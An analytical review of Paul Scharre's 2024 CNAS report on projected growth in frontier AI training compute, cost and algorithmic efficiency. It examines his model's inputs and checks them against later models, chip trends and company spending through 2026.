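# Paul Scharre's 2024 projections of frontier AI training compute and what they mean for regulation

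## What did the report ask, and how does its model work?

Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projects how much computation companies will use to train the largest AI models over the next ten to fifteen years, what it will cost, and how soon less wealthy developers will be able to match the results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on March 13, 2024. The US government had already begun to base AI policy on amounts of computing. The Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and an executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

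Scharre is executive vice president and director of studies at CNAS and has written two books on AI and military power, *Army of None* and *Four Battlegrounds*. Before joining CNAS, he worked at the Defense Department, where he led the group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the report. Nearly all of the data come from Epoch, a research group that compiles statistics on AI models and chips, and Scharre acknowledges an "enormous debt" to it. His own contribution is to combine Epoch's growth rates into projections and apply them to policy questions. This makes the report easy to check, but it also means that every growth rate in it depends on one research group's estimates.

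Scharre asks six questions. If current trends continued, how far would training compute and cost rise? How much of that growth could private companies pay for? What happens if chips stop improving? How quickly does a given level of capability become affordable to others? What would training cost a developer who cannot buy newer chips, for instance because of export controls? Does a legal threshold set at a fixed amount of compute still work as hardware and algorithms improve?

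Scharre calls his answers projections, "not intended as predictions". In the constant-growth projection, every measured rate continues. In a constrained projection, spending growth slows a little each year, by an amount he calls arbitrary, and chips stop improving around 2031. Scharre does not explain in the constant-growth projection why compute grows as fast as it does. The limit on growth could be chips, data, money or the engineering of very large clusters, and he does not say which.

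### The quantities and how they combine

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes data. Each step of arithmetic this takes, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip runs. In *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) use a unit called the petaFLOPS-day, which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly what a standard laptop can do in a year. At that rate, the laptop would have needed about 240,000 years to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model from which Scharre's projections start.

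Compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more. Price-performance tracks what the dollar buys: it is the computing speed per dollar of hardware, in FLOP per second per dollar. So:

*growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance*

Scharre writes this with delta signs, but the terms are growth factors, not differences. If a lab triples its budget and chips provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, the lab gets 4.2 times as much compute.

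Algorithms improve as well. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a fixed level of performance requires, and it doubles when half the compute suffices. That gives the second identity:

*growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency*

Scharre measures effective compute as the number of FLOP a developer using 2022 methods would need to match a model's performance.

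Algorithmic efficiency is the slipperiest of these quantities, since nobody can read it off a price list. Scharre took his figure from a paper that was still forthcoming when he wrote. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a standard scaling law:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

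Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of text in its training data, and the other letters are constants. They then let N and D each grow by a fixed percentage for each year later a model was published, so that a model built with later methods performs like a larger model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to a single rate for compute, which came out as a doubling every 8.4 months.

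This covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. It excludes gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step. "Performance" here means how accurately a model predicts Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank, not how well it writes software or does chemistry.

The multiplication in the second identity also assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace whatever happens to compute. Scharre concedes that this may be wrong in either direction. If compute growth slowed, researchers might put more effort into algorithms, or algorithmic progress might slow too, because growing compute helps researchers test ideas quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) has since given his doubt some experimental support, finding that the measured algorithmic gains depend strongly on the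 scale of compute.

### The inputs, and the growth of cost

Five numbers drive the model. The two for GPT-4 are Epoch's estimates, since developers rarely report such figures.

| Input | Central value | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ (90%) | Epoch estimate for 2022 |
| Cost of GPT-4's final training run | $50 million | $30 to $90 million (90%) | Epoch estimate for 2022 |
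| Doubling time, training compute of the largest models | 7.0 months | 5.7 to 8.6 months (95%) | 47 large models, 2015–2023 |
| Doubling time, price-performance | 2.1 years | 1.6 to 2.91 years (95%) | 47 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 |
| Doubling time, algorithmic efficiency | 8.4 months | 5.3 to 13 months (95%) | Over 200 language-model evaluations, 2012–2023 |

In the published version of their paper Ho and colleagues give a slightly wider interval for algorithmic efficiency, around 5 to 14 months.

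The table omits the growth of cost. Few developers publish what they spend, so Scharre infers cost growth by subtracting the contribution of better chips from the growth in compute and attributing the rest to higher spending. He subtracts on a logarithmic scale, where growth factors that multiply become rates that add. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by about 3.61 ÷ T orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, where 3.61 is 12 × log₁₀(2).

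- Compute: 3.61 ÷ 7.0 = 0.516 orders of magnitude a year.
- Price-performance: 3.61 ÷ 25.2 = 0.143.
- Spending: 0.516 − 0.143 = 0.373.
- Back to a doubling time: 3.61 ÷ 0.373 = 9.7 months.

In the model, training compute grows about 3.3 times a year, because spending grows 2.4 times and the computing power each dollar buys grows 1.4 times. Spending accounts for nearly three quarters of this growth on a logarithmic scale, so the projection depends more on companies' willingness to pay than on better-value chips. Algorithmic efficiency improves by another factor of 2.7 a year. Effective compute, which combines these gains, grows almost ninefold a year and takes a little over six years to grow by a factor of a million.

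Scharre gives a 95 percent interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the doubling time of cost, treating the errors in compute and price-performance as independent. The interval may be too narrow. Scharre notes that Ben Cottier of Epoch did the same subtraction in early 2023 with older inputs and got 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Scharre's estimated growth rate is nearly twice that, though his data are less than a year newer.

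### Where the line starts

Scharre's projection starts from GPT-4, which used about ten times as much compute as the median trend for large models at the time. No publicly announced model used as much compute until Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which Epoch estimated at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scharre accepts that his projection therefore follows the most compute-intensive model at each date, and that a typical large model should fall well below it.

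The projection takes its growth rate from large models in general, but its starting point from the model trained with the most compute. This works only if the top model keeps using ten times as much compute as the median large model. If the top model fell back to the median, every compute milestone would arrive about two years later, since a tenfold increase takes 1.9 years at 0.516 orders of magnitude a year.

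The other choice was to count only the cost of the final training run, which produced the finished model. The $50 million therefore leaves out earlier runs and experiments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million, which may include them.

Cost estimates like these also depend on who is paying. Most use the price an outsider would pay a cloud provider for the chips, but a lab backed by Google or Microsoft pays less. One estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, came to $35 million at Google's public rates. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the final run cost Google itself around $3 million.

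Scharre is not much concerned about errors in the starting cost. Doubling it only doubles every later cost, which brings each cost milestone forward by one doubling time, 9.7 months. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds. This arithmetic is right, but the projections cover only the costs of single training runs, in 2022 dollars. A company that can just afford the final run on the chart cannot also afford the research program that leads up to it.

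### Why earlier projections ran too high

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Other analysts used this rate to project training costs, and their projections were very high.

Carey used a compute doubling time of 3.5 months and a starting cost of $10 million, and found that the largest experiments would become ten times as expensive every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, about 1 percent of GDP. The trend would reach the private limit in about four years and the government's in five or six. Hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper than expected would delay reaching these limits by only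 three or four years.

Lohn and Musser projected when the largest training run would cost more than US GDP if training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. The date was June 2026 if compute prices stayed flat, November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

Both papers use the extrapolation to show that the trend has to break. Lohn and Musser suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days to train when the trend implied 20,000. They were right. GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than a quarter of what the trend implied for the end of 2021. But they were wrong to expect that progress would then depend much less on massive increases in compute. Compute kept growing at about half the old pace, which is still more than threefold a year.

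The 3.4-month doubling time was too short. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, point out that it was based on 15 systems and assumed a single trend. With 123 systems, they found two trends. Ordinary models had doubled their training compute about every six months since 2010. A separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, used far more compute but grew more slowly, doubling roughly every ten months. Fitting one line through both groups makes the jump between them look like faster growth.

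They were cautious about the ten-month estimate, which came from only 16 models and had an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months. They also admitted relying partly on intuition to decide which models counted as "large-scale". Epoch's 2023 update, which used 47 large models, lowered the estimate to the 7.0 months that Scharre uses.

These differences grow large as they compound. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, doubling every 7.0 months by 380, and doubling every ten months by 64. Scharre uses the same basic method as his predecessors, extending a measured doubling time into the future, but he has more data, gives a range around each rate, and includes a scenario in which growth slows.

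### A million times what?

Scharre projects that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose models of their day) could use about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute and about a million times its effective compute. He makes "no predictions about the specific capabilities" of these models.

CNAS (2024) issued a press release the same day with a bolder headline, that AI models will be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030". In the text below it, CNAS refers more carefully to "effective computing power" and adds the condition that current trends continue, but still gives a firmer date than Scharre does. CNAS also compares future models with "the most advanced models today" in one sentence and with GPT-4 in another. These baselines differ, because by March 2024 Gemini Ultra had used nearly four times GPT-4's compute.

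The main problem is the phrase "more powerful," because effective compute is an input, and measured performance rises far more slowly. In later work for CSET, Lohn noted that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65 to about 75 percent. A pass rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so no such test could show a millionfold gain. But Scharre observes that scaling has in the past produced abilities that smaller models lacked altogether, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark can understate the change.

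The press office's confusion of effective compute with performance also appears in the report. Scharre's equation for effective compute labels the quantity "performance", and the sentence that disclaims predictions refers to a system with "one million times the performance of GPT-4". The model supports a narrower claim, that a developer with only the methods of 2022 would need a million times GPT-4's FLOP to match such a system.

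## How much did it project training compute and cost to grow, and what have later models used?

Scharre's two projections stay close until the late 2020s, then diverge quickly. In the table, multiples in brackets are relative to GPT-4. Costs are in 2022 dollars and cover only the final training run.

| Projection | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP), constant growth | 2.3 × 10²⁶ (10×) | 8.0 × 10²⁷ (380×) | 2.8 × 10²⁹ (13,000×) |
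| Training compute (FLOP), constrained | 1.8 × 10²⁶ (9×) | 2.6 × 10²⁷ (100×) | 1.9 × 10²⁸ (900×) |
| Effective compute (2022 FLOP), constant growth | 1.6 × 10²⁷ (80×) | 1.1 × 10³⁰ (50,000×) | 7.8 × 10³² (40 million×) |
| Effective compute (2022 FLOP), constrained | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (60×) | 3.7 × 10²⁹ (20,000×) | 5.3 × 10³¹ (3 million×) |
| Cost of final run, constant growth | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion |
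| Cost of final run, constrained | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

Under constant growth, training compute doubles every 7.0 months, or 3.43 times in the 24 months from 2022 to 2024. That multiplies GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by about 10.8, giving 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency doubles 2.86 times over the same period, a factor of 7.2, which brings effective compute to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

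### Slower spending, then slower chips

In the constrained projection, the doubling time of cost starts at 9.7 months and lengthens by an arbitrary 1.5 months every year, reaching 17 months by 2027 and 22 months by 2030. Scharre slows the growth because he thinks companies will probably increase their spending more slowly as costs approach what they can afford, rather than keep doubling it until they run out of money.

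Slower spending alone delays the projected date at which a model uses 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by only two years, from 2028 to 2030. The later run would also cost less, a little over $4 billion instead of roughly $10 billion, because chips would have improved for two more years.

The other constraint is chip performance. Scharre relies on a 2022 analysis by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, who estimated that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for training, would stop improving sometime between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom. He therefore assumes that performance gains slow from 2027 and end by 2035, which has about the same final effect as an abrupt stop in 2031. The slowdown makes little difference before 2030, but between 2030 and 2036 training compute grows elevenfold in the constrained projection, compared with more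 than a thousandfold under constant growth.

Effective compute keeps growing in both cases because Scharre assumes that algorithmic efficiency continues to double every 8.4 months. In the constrained projection for 2030, training compute is 900 times GPT-4's, and better algorithms multiply that by about 2,800. The headline figure of a million times GPT-4's effective compute therefore depends more on algorithms than on hardware and money. This is a weakness because the scenario slows everything except algorithms, and Scharre himself doubts whether algorithmic progress would continue if compute growth slowed.

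### How much the growth rates matter

When Scharre reruns the constant-growth projection with the high and low ends of his intervals, the growth rate affects the result far more than the starting cost does. The largest training run of 2030 costs $7 billion if cost doubles every 13.5 months and $450 billion if it doubles every 7.3 months. By 2036 the fast case reaches $400 trillion, about 17 times the US GDP figure Scharre uses, so the far end of these charts is not credible as a forecast.

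The projected dates vary less than the projected amounts. Compute reaches 10²⁸ FLOP between 2027 and 2029 across the whole interval, and the cost of a training run reaches $20 billion between 2027 and 2032. Scharre concludes that errors in the growth rate mostly shift milestones by one to three years. Policymakers can therefore use the projections to estimate roughly when a milestone will be reached, but not to determine how large models will be in 2030.

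The arbitrary slowdown affects the projection about as much as the measured rates do over this period. The 2030 training run costs $16 billion if the doubling time lengthens by 0.5 months a year, and $2 billion if it lengthens by 2.5 months a year.

### What models since GPT-4 have used

Most figures for training compute are outside estimates, and their quality varies a lot. Epoch AI multiplies model size by the amount of training data when it knows both, or works from the number of chips and the length of the run. When it lacks the data for either method, it infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor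 of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Epoch also revises its estimates. Scharre used its figure of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, which it has since lowered to 5 × 10²⁵.

Companies' disclosures tend to be vague. After an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, Anthropic said the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

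The best available figure for 2026 is secondhand. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 50 million times as many as for GPT-1 in 2018. Forum guesses are higher, including one of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Times GPT-4 | Quality of the figure |
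|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Epoch estimate, low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Epoch estimate, high precision |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Epoch estimate, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Epoch estimate, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 | Epoch estimate, speculative |
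| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Epoch estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | over 40 | Newspaper figure, secondhand |

Scharre projected that the largest training run would cross 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024, though he warned that the real date would depend on the plans of a handful of labs. The first model Epoch placed above that level was xAI's Grok 3, which came about a year later than projected but exceeded the level by a wide margin. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 16 months of growth from GPT-4's level, so a crossing in early 2024 implies that the projection starts in late 2022. Constant growth from then reaches about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, when Grok 3 was released, and Grok 3 was above that. Grok 4 was still roughly on the projected trend that July.

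Grok 4 then remained the largest known training run for more than a year, and Epoch AI still listed it as such in September 2026. Scharre's tables omit 2025 and 2026, but his formulas give 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025 and 2.4 × 10²⁷ for 2026 under constant growth, and 5 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ in the constrained projection. GPT-6 Astra's training compute is close to the constrained figure for 2026 and less than half the constant-growth figure.

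### Faster growth, smaller runs

This seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Scharre assumed it would grow 3.3-fold a year. If growth was faster than that, the largest runs should be above his projection.

Much of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020 came before Scharre's projection begins. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and finished training about two years after GPT-3 came out, so compute grew roughly eightfold a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, record training compute rose 24-fold in about three years, or a little under threefold a year. A trend fitted from 2020 onward averages the two periods.

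Scharre's choice of starting point adds to this. GPT-4 used so much more compute than the typical large model that other developers could grow much faster than 3.3 times a year just by catching up. A trend that starts at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and grows fivefold a year would overtake Scharre's after about five and a half years, around 2028.

Some of the shortfall may also come from missing data. Epoch can only list training runs it has enough information to estimate, so the largest known run is a lower bound on the true maximum. Epoch doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because those models use extra compute when they answer. It therefore gives no estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

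The most important reason, though, is that developers began using their compute for other things. The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier GPT generations had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

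Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the absence of very large models partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would probably have used around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips for experiments and for inference (running finished models for users). Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a pre-trained model for good answers, also gave comparable gains for a time at a tiny fraction of the cost.

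Bigger training runs had also disappointed. Josh You believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite xAI's enormous training run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, compared with about 11-fold for two years of growth at Scharre's rate. Yet GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of that period with a numerical estimate, used only three times GPT-4's training compute. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). R&D took a larger share in 2024, but Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of that year's R&D compute went to experiments, not final training runs.

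Anthropic divides its compute spending differently, but it also spends far more than a single model's training run would require. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, the same rate Scharre assumed for the largest training run. The largest run would have stayed on his constant-growth line if developers had kept giving it the same share of the world's AI chips, but its share fell.

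This could reverse. Scharre suspected that the difficulty of connecting huge numbers of chips might limit training more than money did, and in 2025 xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single site large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. By September 2026 the largest data center Epoch AI knew of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of recent years. Judging by the chips and time GPT-4 reportedly took, that site could finish 10²⁷ FLOP in a little under two months. Transformer also cites Epoch researchers who thought reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year, which would make large pre-training runs attractive again. Josh You expected no new run with 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training until 2027. GPT-6 Astra may have come close to that a year early, unless the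 New York Times total includes a lot of reinforcement learning.

Other trends point toward slower growth. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI also finds in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

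### What a run costs and what a company spends

Scharre inferred that training costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and this estimate has held up well for the years before his report. He calculated it by subtracting one growth rate from another. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) instead estimated the hardware and energy costs of individual models. It also found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not independent, since Cottier works at Epoch and the studies share much of their data.

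The cost of a single run has probably grown more slowly since then. Scharre puts GPT-4's cost at $50 million for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and in his model a dollar buys 3.7 times as much compute four years later. At that price, training GPT-6 Astra would have cost roughly $570 million, which would mean growth of about 1.8 times a year since GPT-4. For 2026, the constrained projection gives about $720 million and the constant-growth projection gives $1.5 billion.

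The true cost could be higher, because compute has not become cheaper for every buyer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic was paying "significantly more" for compute on short-term commitments than under its multi-year deals.

Company budgets have grown much faster than this. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion, about three times its 2024 spending. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and, by Epoch AI's count, nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

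Scharre assumed that a large private company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training if the payoff justified it, and he used $20 billion as a reference point. He based this on companies' existing capital expenditures, such as Meta's $32 billion and the chipmaker TSMC's $36 billion in 2022. He thought anything beyond that would historically have required a government. The Apollo program cost about $25 billion a year at its peak, in 2022 dollars.

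That limit was too low when measured against total spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capital spending of the largest cloud and data center companies at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year. Most of that pays for buildings and chips that will serve many customers for years, not for training frontier models. OpenAI's $50 billion is a better test. If OpenAI still divides its compute evenly, about $25 billion of that will go to R&D in 2026, already past Scharre's reference point.

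No single training run has yet tested the spending limit Scharre assumed. A $570 million run would take up about 1 percent of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. The largest known runs have ended up near his constrained projection, but the spending limit is not the reason, since the companies could have paid for much larger runs.

Scharre allowed that AI revenue might let companies spend more than he assumed. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, and it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI projected in *The finances of AI* that the large cloud companies' capital spending would also overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After studying Anthropic's plans that August, Epoch's Campbell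 Hutcheson still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

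## How fast did it expect capabilities to spread, and have they?

Scharre expected rising costs to leave frontier training to a handful of wealthy companies. He also expected many other developers to catch up with any frontier model within a few years, because the cost of matching a past model keeps falling, by his estimate roughly 1,000-fold in five years.

Scharre's own growth rates imply that the cost falls about 735-fold in five years, and that the full 1,000-fold decline takes three months longer. Over the five years, price-performance doubles 2.4 times, which makes compute 5.2 times cheaper, and algorithmic efficiency doubles 7.1 times, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of 141. Algorithms account for three quarters of the decline on a logarithmic scale. The five-year decline would be only about 80-fold if both rates were at the slow ends of their intervals, and about 22,000-fold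 if both were at the fast ends.

Together, the two gains halve the cost of matching a given model every 6.3 months. GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022, so matching it should have cost about $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. At that rate, a developer could match a $1.5 billion model from 2026 for $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031.

Scharre argues that as training gets cheaper, enough developers will be able to afford a model that one of them will probably publish its trained parameters. After that, nobody else would need to train it. He cites Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator that cost $600,000 to train.

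### What matching an older model has cost

Earlier falls in training cost fit Scharre's rates well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, and Scharre's rates give 197-fold. The paper also cites GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, while Scharre's rates imply a 14-fold fall over the same two years.

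The best-documented case for GPT-4 itself is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It beat the original GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks. Its final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. Scharre projected $4 million for 2024, for a somewhat weaker model. Both the $5.6 million and the $50 million for GPT-4 leave out earlier research, experiments and salaries, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

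A smaller model suggests an even faster decline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, scores about as well as GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that it used only as much training compute as GPT-3, nearly 70 times less than GPT-4. At the prices in Scharre's model, that compute would have cost about $280,000 in 2025, whereas he projected that matching GPT-4 would cost nearly $1 million that year. But similar scores on one exam are weak evidence that two models are equally capable, and gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

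Distillation, which Scharre does not model, complicates both cases. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. Developers normally count only the new model's training compute, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. DeepSeek used its own R1 reasoning model to improve V3 late in training. OpenAI has not published what it trained gpt-oss-20b on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's efficiency came from the company's larger models.

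Distillation therefore makes catching up cheaper than Scharre's projection implies, but only for developers with access to a stronger model's outputs. It doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level of capability.

Many people who want a capability can run an existing model instead of training one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Scharre projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.7 a year.

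### Have chips and algorithms kept up the pace?

Chip price-performance has kept pace with Scharre's projections and may have improved slightly faster. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, compared with every 2.1 years in Scharre's projections. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The new estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it is not a direct update of the 2.1-year estimate. At the new rate, the cost of compute would fall about sevenfold over five years instead of fivefold.

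Later estimates of algorithmic progress are generally higher than Scharre's, and so uncertain that they do little to confirm his figure. Anson Ho, joint first author of the paper behind Scharre's 8.4-month figure, surveyed them for Epoch AI in 2026. Central estimates range from 3 to 20 times a year, and one interval runs from 2 to 200. Ho's own paper had estimated 3 times a year, and a recalculation with newer data widened the interval on that estimate to between 1.5 and 64. Counting gains from reasoning training and other work done after pre-training, Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

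Ho also takes seriously a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill. The 2024 paper assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given date. If labs with more compute also had better methods, the statistical analysis could fail to separate their effects. Whitfill argues that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The gains may also depend on scale, which is a bigger problem for small developers. Scharre assumes that a better algorithm cuts compute by the same proportion at every scale, so one that halves it for a huge model also halves it for a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher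 one. Most other improvements gave about the same gain at every size, and the ones tested added up to less than tenfold.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the improvements make training about 3,400 times more efficient than in 2012. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At a tiny compute budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

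This weakens Scharre's projection in two ways. A developer who tries to match a model with less compute moves toward the scales where newer methods help least, so each further saving is harder to get. The 8.4-month rate also includes the gain from inventing transformers, which developers trying to match GPT-4 can't get again because GPT-4 was already a transformer.

The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but not conclusive. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the headline result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Matching GPT-4 in 2026 at Scharre's rates would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is modest by current standards but not tiny. Ho and colleagues had tried versions of their model in which the benefits of scale changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)*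 accepts the finding but suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large scales because their compute was growing. Researchers with little compute might have found different methods.

A second experiment comes closer to a small developer's situation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the best-known public methods and public datasets of each period from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the six years, better data contributed a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. The experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han warn that some design improvements may help only at larger scales. Better data may instead help small models most, because they have less capacity to waste on poor text.

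The estimates lead to very different five-year projections, even if chips improve exactly as Scharre assumed:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Fall in training cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as used by Scharre | 2.7× | 735-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 2023 budgets | 2.1× | about 210-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 1.3× | about 20-fold |
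| Patel and Han, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | about 50-fold |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | about 500,000-fold |

DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-20b show that matching GPT-4 became about as cheap as Scharre projected, or cheaper. But skilled companies made both models and had stronger models of their own to learn from, so a small developer who trains from scratch with public methods should probably expect costs to fall more slowly than he projected.

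### Leaders benefit too

Even a 1,000-fold fall in training costs would not let small developers catch up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level on the same budget. The companies that spend the most therefore still reach each new capability first, and they have more advanced ones by the time smaller developers can afford it.

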